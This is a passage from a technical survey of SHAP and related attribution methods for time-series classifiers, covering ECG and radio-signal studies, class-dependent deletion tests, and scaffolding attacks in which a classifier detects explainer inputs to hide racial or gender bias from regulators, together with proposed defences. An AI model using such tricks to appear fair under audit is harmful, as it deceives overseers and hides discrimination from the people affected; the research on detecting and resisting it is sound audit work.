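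Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, grouped SHAP values by class in a study of radio signals. Their network classifies each signal as one of 11 modulation types, which are ways of encoding information on a radio wave. Each input has 128 time points with two values each. They explained 330 labelled signals with expected gradients, the method underlying Gradient SHAP, so each signal had 11 sets of attributions, one for each type.

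Dong and colleagues tested the network under attacks that make small changes to a signal so that the network misclassifies it. These attacks target the classifier, not the explanation. For one attack strength, they drew a heatmap with the true signal types as rows and the predicted types as columns. Each cell showed the sum of the SHAP values for predicting one type as another, over all the relevant signals and all 128 time points. They compared the heatmap by eye with a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network predicts each type for signals of each true type. The two looked alike, and they took this as support for using SHAP.

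But the two charts should look alike even if SHAP assigns credit to the wrong time points. A signal's attributions add up to its score minus the average background score. If 30 signals of one type receive an average probability of 0.7 for some label, and the background average is 0.1, their SHAP values for that label add up to $30\times(0.7-0.1)=18$. Moving credit from one time point to another doesn't change this total, so the heatmap mostly repeats the classifier's predictions.

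Dong and colleagues also summed the SHAP values for the true type at each time point across all signals. As the attack grew stronger, the 128 sums fell and more became negative. If the background stays the same, the total of these sums has to fall whenever the attack lowers the probability of the true type. The changes at individual time points contain new information, but summing across signals assumes that a time point plays a similar role in each signal.

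Their defence removes the time points with the most negative sums from every signal and retrains the network on attacked signals. They kept some negative points because a point that makes one type harder to recognise may help with another. At the strongest attack level, the defence raised accuracy by about 25% to 51%, depending on the attack method. It also did better than retraining alone, which is stronger evidence than the heatmap that removing points helps. To find out whether the SHAP ranking is responsible, they would have to compare the defence with one that removes the same number of points at random.

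### Heartbeats aligned before averaging

The R peak, the main upward spike of the QRS complex, is a natural landmark in a heartbeat. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) used it to combine explanations across patients. They trained two convolutional networks using a dataset of 21,799 ECGs. The networks score each diagnosis separately, so the zero-sum rule does not apply.

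Wagner and colleagues compared four attribution methods other than SHAP. These were saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each point, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network. They trained networks to predict the height of one wave in each lead, then checked whether the attributions fell on that wave. They report that only saliency put the largest attributions around the right wave in all six experiments, while the other methods gave more weight to the QRS complex. But they acknowledge that a network might use the R peak in that complex to locate the wave, in which case attributions to the R peak would be correct. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) tested eleven methods with different measures and found Grad-CAM the most suitable.

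Wagner and colleagues trained a separate network to find the R peaks. They cut out the signal and its attributions from 300 milliseconds before each peak to 500 milliseconds after, and combined these pieces into a typical beat for each diagnosis. They also calculated the average attribution of each named part of the heartbeat in each lead, corrected for the part's length. For each diagnosis, they used the 100 recordings with the highest predicted scores. This selection makes the pattern clearer, but it leaves out doubtful cases and most missed ones.

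For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, both networks had the highest attributions at the R peaks in leads V5, V1 and V6. A common clinical rule adds the height of the R peak in V5 to the depth of the S wave, the dip after the R peak, in V1. The attributions matched the rule's use of the R peak in V5 but showed little sign of its use of the S wave in V1. For past heart attacks at the front of the heart, the attributions were concentrated in V1 and V2 between the start of the QRS complex and the R peak, which doctors also examine.

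Saliency maps have no sign, so these charts show where the score is sensitive but not whether a higher wave would raise or lower the score. Aligning the beats also removes everything that varies from beat to beat. If a classifier recognises atrial fibrillation by the irregular intervals between beats, an average of single beats can't show that.

SHAP values could be aligned in the same way, but this study does not show how well that would work. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes a study that found that SHAP and another explainer, LIME, agreed strongly with the features cardiologists use to diagnose conduction problems.

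Many time series have no landmark like the R peak. *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification* (Skandali, 2026) proposes finding segments shared by a whole class. One method segments each series separately and then chooses shared boundaries by vote. The other treats all the series as channels of a single recording and segments them together. Shared boundaries let us compare the same segment across series, but they don't help if the pattern occurs at different times in different series.

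### Clustering before averaging

Even aligned recordings can contain several patterns under one label. Wagner and colleagues tested whether clustering the attributions would separate them. They trained a network to recognise heart attacks as one broad class, then took 702 recordings of attacks at the front of the heart and 1,250 of attacks at the lower wall. The network had not learned this distinction from its labels. They sorted the recordings into two clusters, using three kinds of data in turn:

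| Data used for clustering | Recordings in the right cluster |
|---|---|
| Aligned attributions | 90% |
| Aligned heartbeats | 75% |
| The network's internal features | 61% |

Putting every recording in the larger group would be right 64% of the time, so the attributions added a good deal. However, Wagner and colleagues chose the clustering method and settings for each kind of data by how well the results matched the known answer. The 90% is therefore the best result among the settings they tried, and someone without the answer might do worse.

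They then clustered the attributions for a single diagnosis, a heart attack affecting the front wall and the septum between the heart's chambers. In the simpler network, one cluster had an average probability of 0.27 for a front-wall attack and 0.41 for a normal ECG, compared with 0.72 and 0.09 across all recordings with this diagnosis. Women made up 69% of the cluster and 53% of the whole group. They looked more closely at ten of the women's recordings and found that these would be classed as normal variants by modern standards. A single average for the diagnosis would have mixed these recordings with those of severe heart attacks.

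Ten recordings are too few to estimate how many labels are outdated, but they show why it is worth looking for subgroups before averaging. One way is to plot the attributions for a whole dataset in two dimensions and look for different strategies in the model's behaviour, as Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) propose in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*. With SHAP, analysts would also have to repeat the estimates with new random samples, because sampling noise can move a recording from one cluster to another.

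## When an attribution test favours one class

Averaging an explainer's test scores over many recordings can hide differences between classes. For example, an explainer with a respectable average on a deletion test may do well on one class and no better than a random ranking on the other. The cause can be the explainer, the test or how the classifier tells the classes apart.

### Deleting from both ends of the ranking

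A fragile classifier's prediction can collapse whichever points a deletion test removes first. The degradation score allows for this by running the test twice, once from the most important point down and once from the least important point up:

$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i-M_i\right)$$

Here $M_i$ is the probability of the class after replacing the $i$ most important points, $L_i$ is the probability after replacing the $i$ least important ones, and $m$ is the number of steps. The score lies between −1 and 1. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked points mattered more.

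For the "and" classifier with the ranking A, B, C, hiding A lowers the score to 0.1, while hiding C leaves it at 0.9, so the first gap is 0.8. Once B is also hidden, both scores are 0.1 and the gap is 0. The degradation score is therefore 0.4, and the reverse ranking gets −0.4.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used more explainers and more replacement values to test the similar gap that Blücher and colleagues had proposed for images. The rankings of explainers still changed somewhat.

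### How a replacement value can resemble a class

Suppose the "and" classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.9 for a normal recording that contains neither abnormal shape. Replacing a segment with a flat line does not add an abnormal shape, so the probability stays at 0.9 whichever segments are replaced first. Every ranking of the segments, including the correct one, therefore gets a degradation score of 0. In an abnormal recording, the flat line removes the evidence for "abnormal", so the test works as intended.

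A different replacement can reverse the pattern. If the classifier mistakes spiky noise for an abnormal heartbeat, replacing values with noise will change the labels of normal recordings but not abnormal ones.

Picard and colleagues suggest testing the classifier on an input made up entirely of replacement values. This input contains no evidence, so the classifier should score all classes about equally. Their image classifiers instead confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements they tried. Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that ROCKET, a time-series classifier, behaved the same way when given a series of zeros.

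### The FordB result

Gregor Baer, Isel Grau and two colleagues looked for such effects in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They used four public datasets: FordA and FordB, which are engine recordings with two classes; Wafer, with two classes of very different sizes; and ElectricDevices, with seven classes. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each.

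The five explainers were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in the output. They explained 300 test series per class and replaced 2% of the points at a time, stopping at half the series. They tried six replacement strategies:

- zero
- the average of the preceding stretch of the series
- Gaussian noise
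- uniform noise
- the original value with its sign flipped
- the series' maximum minus the original value

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. Since the datasets are standardised, zero is the average value.

Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion scored best on average, but scores depended strongly on the values that replaced the original points. For ResNet on FordA, Gradient SHAP scored 0.072 with zeros and −0.040 with Gaussian noise. Its attributions were the same in both tests, so someone who had run only the noise test would have concluded that it ranked the points backwards.

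The researchers then examined FordB by class, using InceptionTime as the classifier and local averages as replacement values. Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion had clearly positive scores for many series of class 1 but scores around zero for class 0. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores for class 1 and scores around zero for class 0. The researchers could therefore learn little about any of the five explainers from class 0, and the average scores mostly reflected class 1. With feature occlusion, class 0 barely responded to any of the six strategies.

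Older results show a similar pattern. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, trained a small network on FordB and replaced points in order of attribution until the predicted class changed. When they set single points to zero, exactly 1,777 of the 3,636 predictions changed with each of six of their seven explainers. The six included Gradient SHAP, DeepLiftSHAP and KernelSHAP. Class 1 makes up 48.8% of these series, or about 1,774, so the count probably depends much more on the size of the class that responds than on the explainers. Schlegel and Keim suspected that the network had learned a range of values typical of one class and assigned everything else to the other.

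But this depended on how they replaced the points. When they instead set stretches of 50 points to zero, the number of changed predictions ranged from 1,557 with occlusion to 3,472 with KernelSHAP.

### A score that penalises differences between classes

To make uneven results visible, Baer and his colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

$$DS_c=\overline{DS}-\alpha\,\Delta$$

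For two classes, $\Delta$ is half the absolute difference between the class averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the paper's example, an explainer scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, so its average is 0.5, which looks moderately good. With $\alpha=1$ the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

With two equally large groups and $\alpha=1$, the adjusted score is always the lower of the two class averages. This makes it possible to work out both class averages from the published figures. The table does this for Gradient SHAP, with InceptionTime as the classifier and zeros as the replacement:

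| Dataset | Average | Class-adjusted score, equal to the lower class average | Higher class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| FordB | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.147 |
| Wafer | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.064 |

FordA has the best average of the three and the worst result for a single class. Across the study, the replacements with the highest averages often had the largest differences between classes.

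Changing the replacement constant can easily change the result. On Wafer, again with InceptionTime, Gradient SHAP's adjusted score was 0.036 with a constant of 0 and −0.224 with a constant of −0.5. Negative constants gave negative adjusted scores on most datasets, which suggests that values below the average resembled one class more than the other.

The adjusted score is harder to interpret when the classes differ in size. Suppose 90% of the series belong to a class with an average score of 0.30 and the rest to a class with an average of 0. The overall average is 0.27, the penalty is 0.15 and the adjusted score is 0.12, which is not close to either class's average. With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference between pairs of classes. If an explainer scores 1 on six classes and 0 on the seventh, the adjusted score is still 0.71. The researchers acknowledge that averaging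 over pairs may understate class differences on ElectricDevices. Listing the average for each class avoids both problems.

### Location scores and deletion scores

The results on public datasets can't show whether Gradient SHAP explained class 0 of FordB badly, because nobody knows which points the network used. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used constructed data to look for the cause in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. This second study tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, but not SHAP, so its results are only indirect evidence about SHAP.

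Each series has 150 points of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it is twice as long, at 60 points instead of 30. ResNet and InceptionTime classified at least 90% of the test series correctly on every dataset, except that InceptionTime's accuracy was only 72% on pulses of different strength.

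Baer and colleagues scored each explanation in two ways. The degradation score used zeros or fresh noise as replacements. The location score measured whether the highest attributions fell on the pattern, using precision and recall as Ismail and colleagues had done. Baer and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a point as highlighted step by step, computed the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and rescaled it:

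$$\text{location score}=\frac{\text{area}-p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of the series that the pattern covers. A random ranking gets about 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Feature occlusion on ResNet is a clear case. These are its scores for waves of different strength:

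| Score | Class 0, weak wave | Class 1, strong wave |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Degradation, zeros | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| Degradation, noise | 0.334 | 0.229 |

On degradation scores alone, the explanations of class 0 would seem better, although they highlighted the wave less often. The rank correlations between the two kinds of score, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a high degradation score did little to predict whether an explanation had highlighted the pattern.

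These results combine both networks. Averaging the published degradation scores puts class 0 ahead on all six datasets with pulses, waves or trends for ResNet, but on only two of them for InceptionTime. The contradiction therefore comes largely from ResNet, and a third network might have changed the count again.

### Possible causes

Part of the difference could come from the test. Both classes in the constructed data contain a pattern, so the networks were never trained on a series without one. Once the test has erased the pattern, the network still outputs some class, and deletion will hardly change its output for series of that class. ResNet may assign series without a pattern to class 1, which would explain its low degradation scores for that class. Running the networks on pure noise and on zeros would check this.

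In the datasets with patterns of different length, the number of deletions also differed between classes, because Baer and colleagues replaced as many points as the pattern contained (30 for class 0 and 60 for class 1). Suppose the two deletion curves are 0.8 apart for the first 15 steps and meet after that. The degradation score is then 0.4 over 30 steps but 0.2 over 60. The different number of deletions can't fully explain the contradictory scores, because they also occurred with patterns of equal length and different strength.

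The explainers may also have done better on class 1. A strong or long pattern stands out more from the noise, so its attributions may be cleaner. Baer and colleagues favour this view because the class differences also appeared in the location scores, which do not use replacement values. But a location score depends on both the explainer and the network, and a network need not use the whole pattern.

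A network can recognise a level shift by the jumps at its edges and ignore the flat part between them. Suppose it uses ten points just inside the edges, and a correct explanation ranks those ten first and all other points at random. The location score is then about 0.28 for a shift of 60 points and about 0.42 for a shift of 30 points. The explanation is equally correct for both classes, but the score favours the one with the shorter pattern, even after the correction for chance. Class 0 had the higher location score in only one dataset, the one with level shifts of different length. Baer and colleagues also suggest that attributions concentrated on the points of change, and acknowledge that models may legitimately rely on such sparse markers.

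A network might also use something outside the marked pattern. Baer (2026), describing *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such test data, warns that classes may accidentally differ in their general statistics and that a model can exploit this. The constructed datasets may have this problem because Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately, which divides a series with a strong wave by a larger number. For waves that cover 40% of the series, the noise outside the wave then has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. By a rough calculation, that difference alone could identify the class of about nine series in ten. If a network used it, a correct explanation would highlight noise and get a poor location score. Dividing all series by the same constant would remove the difference.

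Finally, a classifier may need more evidence for one class than for another. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) found that ResNet's explanations on FordA scored higher for engines with a symptom than for engines without one. They attribute this to the network relying on only a few time points to predict "symptom", so deleting those points is enough to change the prediction. The replacement values that worked best also differed between the two classes.

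The "and" and "or" classifiers show how large this effect can be. Both have the same exact Shapley values, with A and B ranked above C. If the test stops after one deletion, the degradation score is 0.8 for the "and" classifier but 0 for the "or" classifier, because B alone still supports the prediction. A network that needs two signs together for one class and either of two signs for another would get the same uneven scores, even with perfect attributions.

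For SHAP, researchers could test the explainer separately by comparing its estimates with exact Shapley values for each class. If the errors are equal across classes but the degradation scores differ, estimation error does not explain the difference. Neither study made this comparison.

### What to report for each class

Someone who tests SHAP on a real classifier usually has no marked patterns and must rely on deletion. The following results would let readers see whether the test worked for every class:

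- The number of series in each class, and whether the grouping uses true or predicted labels.
- Both deletion curves and the average degradation score for each class. Two flat curves mean that the classifier did not respond. Two curves that fall together mean that it responded to any deletion.
- The class and probability that the classifier assigns to a series made up entirely of replacement values.
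- The same scores for several replacements, including some that push the prediction towards each class.
- The predicted class before and after deletion, which Schlegel and Keim include in their reporting card.

The class average should come with a measure of consistency. Šimić and colleagues use a version of the degradation score that gives the first deletions more weight, and subtract the share of series with negative scores from the share with positive scores. If 240 of 300 series score positive and 60 score negative, the result is 0.6. A barely positive score counts as much as a large one, so a class that hardly responds to the deletions can still look consistent. They therefore combine this number with the average score into a single index.

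They recommend ranking explainers with several replacements and giving more weight to the replacements under which the best explainer reaches a high index. They found that zeros, the series' average and a filter that emphasises abrupt changes were generally good defaults. But weighting by overall averages alone could favour replacements with large class differences, since the replacements with the highest averages in the FordB study often had the largest differences. Computing the weights separately for each class would reduce that risk.

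Their tests also included KernelSHAP, with default settings and every time point as a player. On one FordA network, KernelSHAP's index was 0.0047, below the 0.0093 of a random ranking, with the replacement that gave the highest index for any explainer. Schlegel and Keim had rated KernelSHAP the best of their seven explainers, but they counted changed labels and never deleted the low-ranked points, so they could not tell whether those points mattered as much as the high-ranked ones.

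Marked patterns are still useful for a trial run before testing a real classifier. *xaitimesynth* records where it places each pattern and offers several location scores. One is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the pattern, and another checks only whether the highest attribution does. The package has no deletion scores, so a user who wants to compare the two kinds of test for each class has to add them. High accuracy, which Baer presents as the usual reason to assume that a model relies on the planted pattern, can also come from a shortcut. A more direct check is to generate series without the pattern and see whether the classifier can still tell the classes apart.

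Recent studies describe their replacements more carefully but don't always separate the classes. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) compares Gradient SHAP with other rankings, specifies three replacement rules, and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. However, it records only one accuracy for the whole test set at each deletion step. If half the series belonged to a class for which deletion never changed the predictions, that accuracy could still fall from 100% to 50% and look like a success for the explainer.

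## A biased model built to look fair under SHAP

The misleading attributions in the earlier sections were mostly accidental, but a model's owner can also produce them on purpose, as Slack and colleagues showed for SHAP in 2020. Most later research on such models builds on their study.

In the study, a company wants to use its biased classifier for decisions such as bail or credit. Regulators can send the classifier inputs and see its outputs but can't look inside it. They explain its predictions with SHAP or with LIME, an explainer that adds random noise to an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The company controls the classifier and has a sample of realistic data. It doesn't change the explainer, the case being explained or the finished attributions.

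The experiments used three tables of data:

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Florida | High or low risk of reoffending | Race |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crime above or below the median | Share of white residents |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Good or bad customer | Gender |

The biased classifier used only the sensitive feature. On COMPAS, it predicted a high risk for every African American defendant and a low risk for everyone else. The altered version kept this rule for inputs that looked like real cases, but followed a harmless rule for inputs that looked artificial. The harmless rule used one or two decoy features, such as a random number or loan payments relative to income. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja,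 2021) compares the trick to the Dieselgate scandal, in which car software recognised emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them.

### How often the sensitive feature lost first place

Both explainers ranked the sensitive feature first for the original classifier. The table shows how often it lost first place after the alteration:

| Dataset | Decoy features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
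| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1 | 91% | 85% |
| COMPAS | 2 | Nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | Nearly all | 71% |

Under LIME, the sensitive feature still reached the top three in some cases, but only about as often as features the model ignored. Slack and colleagues plot the top-three shares for SHAP but don't give the numbers. The first-place figures show that SHAP was harder to mislead. With two decoys, it still ranked race first for a third of COMPAS defendants. This result is weaker than Slack and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that neither explainer flagged the sensitive feature for any test case.

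The difference comes from local accuracy, the rule that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the background average. Suppose a model has ten features, detects every filled-in input, and for those inputs outputs the value of a decoy that is 0 or 1 equally often. For one defendant the decoy is 0, but the model outputs 1 because of race. The SHAP values must then add up to $1-0.5=0.5$. The output reaches 1 only when the last feature is revealed, and each feature is last in a tenth of the possible orders. The decoy therefore gets −0.4 and race gets 0.1, but each of the eight features that the model never uses also gets 0.1, so the SHAP values don't distinguish race from them.

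The versions built to mislead SHAP misclassified some real cases as artificial, so they agreed with the original biased classifier on only 91% of real COMPAS cases, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities. A random harmless rule agrees with the biased classifier half the time by chance, so 75% agreement suggests that the harmless rule decided about half of the communities. The versions built to mislead LIME agreed with the original classifier every time.

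A regulator with real cases could also have caught these models without an explainer, by comparing predictions across groups. But outcomes can differ between groups for several reasons, and regulators use explanations to find out which reason applies.

### Scores for inputs that never occur

Marginal fill-ins can create unrealistic inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a large house with the price of a small one. With ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions mix the case with background data. The model may never receive such mixtures in normal use, so its owner can change its outputs for them without affecting real decisions.

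Training doesn't control the model's outputs on inputs with hidden features either. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If SHAP hides pixels by making them black, its explanation of a photograph of a dog partly reflects that tendency.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how large the effect can be. They used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs the first. They then altered the model to respond to the second feature as well, but only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. Both versions had zero test error, but marginal SHAP ranked the second feature above the first in more than half of the cases for the altered version.

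### Two features that are always equal

In the extreme case, two features are always equal in real data. Suppose each is 0 or 1, so that the only real inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). One model outputs the first feature and another outputs the second. They agree on every real case and differ only on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. For the input (1,1), SHAP gives these attributions to the first and second feature:

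| Fill-in | Model using the first feature | Model using the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With zeros, the difference comes entirely from the impossible inputs. Let $a$ be a model's score at (1,0) and $b$ its score at (0,1). If the first feature is revealed first, it raises the score from 0 to $a$. If it is revealed second, it raises the score from $b$ to 1. Its attribution is the average of the two changes:

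$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a+(1-b)\bigr]$$

Real data do not constrain $a$ and $b$, so models that behave identically in use can have any split of SHAP credit between the two features. The second model is an altered version of the first. It follows the first feature whenever the two features are equal and departs from it only on inputs that never occur.

Conditional fill-ins never produce such inputs. The average prediction is 0.5 when both features are hidden. Once either feature is visible, the other must also be 1, so the prediction is 1. The feature revealed first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. The two models now have the same explanation, but each explanation gives 0.25 to a feature that its model does not use. Janzing and colleagues use this example to argue against the conditional game.

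Suppose the first feature is a borrower's gender and the second is a title, Mr or Ms, that always matches it. A model that uses only the title treats men and women the same way as a model that uses gender. With a baseline of zeros, SHAP gives gender no credit in the title model. This is correct, because the model doesn't use gender directly, but a regulator could easily take it as evidence that the model treats both groups alike. Conditional SHAP values avoid that mistake, but they don't show an engineer who wants to remove the offending input which of the two the model uses.

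### Why this could matter for time series

Neighbouring measurements in a recording are often nearly equal. Two networks that use adjacent time points may therefore produce almost the same output for every real ECG, while SHAP credits a different point in each. Grouping both points into one segment removes this ambiguity, but the same problem can arise between neighbouring segments and channels, which are often strongly correlated too.

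Filling in part of a recording also creates joins between real and filled-in segments. When SHAP reveals the segments in random order, each boundary separates a visible segment from a hidden one in a third of the coalitions, on average. A recording with 12 segments therefore averages between three and four joins per coalition, and a 5,000-point lead in which every measurement is a player averages about 1,700. A biased model could use the abrupt jumps at these joins to detect that the input is artificial. Gradient SHAP doesn't create these joins, but it evaluates the model on blends of two recordings, which may also look unlike real signals.

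This is an inference from how SHAP works. The studies of altered models in this section use tabular data, and the closest work on time series, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), changes the signal instead of the model. The trick may also work less well on noisy signals. A loose electrode can cause a jump in a genuine ECG, so a model that treats every jump as artificial would sometimes apply its harmless rule to real patients.

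The closest supporting evidence comes from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020). The paper used constructed cases with 20 features that normally stay close to the same value, like neighbouring points on a flat stretch of signal. In 1% of cases, the first five features took the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers without error. A correct explanation should give those five features the largest attributions. Marginal SHAP did not for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing values from different cases had itself created outliers. Nobody had tampered with this model, so unrealistic inputs can mislead readers even when the model's owner is honest.

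### Conditional fill-ins as a defence

If SHAP only evaluates a model on realistic inputs, the model's outputs on unrealistic ones can't affect the attributions. Frye and colleagues tested this with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but marginal SHAP, averaged over the data, gave sex a value of zero for the new version. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both versions.

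The main practical drawback of conditional SHAP is that it requires learning which values are likely given the visible ones, and the tests on constructed movement data showed how much the quality of such fill-ins varies. It can also credit features the model doesn't use. With the two correlated features described above, Taufiq and colleagues found that conditional SHAP ranked the unused feature first in more than 30% of cases, even though nobody had altered the model.

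A model's owner can exploit the weakness of conditional fill-ins. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the attack on COMPAS and the crime data, choosing decoys correlated with race to expose this weakness. On both datasets, conditional SHAP then ranked a decoy first more often than it ranked race first.

Their own method, ManifoldShap, is a compromise between the two games. It draws fill-ins as the marginal game does, but ignores any filled-in input outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic data:

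$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

In the experiment with two correlated features, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4% of cases for the original model. For the altered model, it ranked the second feature first in about 10% of cases. On COMPAS and the crime data, it ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first.

These results are less impressive than they look because the attack and the defence used the same region, so the attack changed the model's outputs only where ManifoldShap ignored them. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that changes inside the region can still alter the attributions a great deal, but they did not test an attack that made such changes. A compromise is also not always possible. If the two features are always equal, the realistic region contains only (0,0) and (1,1), and ManifoldShap gives each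 feature 0.25, as the conditional game does. Long recordings may come close to this case, since most random combinations of their parts are unrealistic.

### Fill-ins that are harder to recognise

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also made the fill-ins more realistic, and they tested the result against an owner who had prepared for it. They took fill-ins from several data generators, of which one built from random decision trees generally worked best. The table shows how often KernelSHAP ranked the sensitive feature first for altered models with one decoy:

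| Dataset | Standard fill-ins | Tree-based fill-ins, owner unprepared | Tree-based fill-ins, owner used the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

The defence worked well on COMPAS when the owner did not expect it. It helped little on the other two datasets, and against a prepared owner it did worse than standard fill-ins had done against the original attack. The 43% figure is uncertain because a second experiment with the same settings gave 22%.

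The owner still paid for the deception. With standard fill-ins, the altered COMPAS model had used race for 80% of real defendants. Once it had to recognise tree-based fill-ins, it used race for only 43%, because it could no longer easily tell real cases from artificial ones. The owner can choose how sure the model must be that an input is real before it uses race, and this choice affects how often the model discriminates and how often SHAP reveals it:

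| Certainty required | Defendants judged by race | Defendants for whom SHAP ranked race first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 4% |

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that even a few exposed cases would be enough to alert a regulator. At the strictest setting, about 26 of some 620 test cases would be exposed, so a regulator who checked only a handful would probably miss them. On the other two datasets, a prepared owner left no exposed cases.

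They also tested IME, which estimates Shapley values by permutation sampling. With standard fill-ins and an attack designed for IME, it ranked the sensitive feature first in 77% of COMPAS cases and 67% of credit cases, far more often than KernelSHAP did. They recommend IME for sensitive uses. On the crime data, however, IME ranked the feature first in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 18% for KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling is common in time-series studies, but these figures don't show how well it would resist an altered model there.

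### Checking whether the model changes its behaviour

Instead of changing the fill-ins, a regulator can check whether a model treats SHAP's inputs differently from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, do this by comparing each answer with the model's answers for similar real cases. For any input, they find its nearest neighbours in the regulator's own data and compute

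$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that the model gave the same label, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those it gave the other label. If these distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25 and the answer is suspicious. The regulator calculates scores for real cases and for SHAP's artificial inputs. In effect, the test measures how much lower the artificial inputs score on average.

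For SHAP, this drop was between −0.05 and 0.00 for three unaltered models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for five altered ones, so any threshold between those ranges would have separated the two groups. For LIME, the gap was much narrower. The largest drop for an unaltered model was 0.11, and the smallest for an altered one was 0.12. Eight models are too few to estimate how often the check would raise a false alarm.

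Carmichael and Scheirer use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with suspicious answers and generating new ones until they have enough. They then measured the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering of the features and the features the model really used. On the credit data, the correlation was 0.24 without an attack, 0.12 with one and 0.27 after the repair.

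The regulator needs realistic data that the owner is unlikely to have used, and must query the model many times. On COMPAS, the detection score stabilised only with more than 1,000 artificial inputs per case, although a tenth of the available training data was enough to score them. The tests used the original attack, in which the owner does not know about the check. The check has not been tested on a model designed to pass it, or on one that changes its behaviour only occasionally.

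For recordings, the regulator would also need a distance measure that allows for shifts in time, because two identical heartbeats can look very different point by point if one starts slightly later. The classifiers in these tests followed simple rules, but a neural network may give erratic outputs for a spliced ECG and so be wrongly flagged as built to fool SHAP.

### Multiplying SHAP by LIME

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP and LIME by multiplying their values for each feature. The idea came from a difference that Slack and colleagues had found between the two methods on COMPAS. They used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well an altered model recognised artificial inputs. SHAP began to miss the model's use of race at an F1 score of about 0.45, and its results worsened gradually as the score rose. LIME did not fail until the score reached about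 0.8, but its results then worsened abruptly.

On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy at identifying race stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against attacks designed for SHAP or LIME. They say they did not manage to build an attack on SHLIME itself, which limits the comparison, and did not test how well it explains ordinary models.

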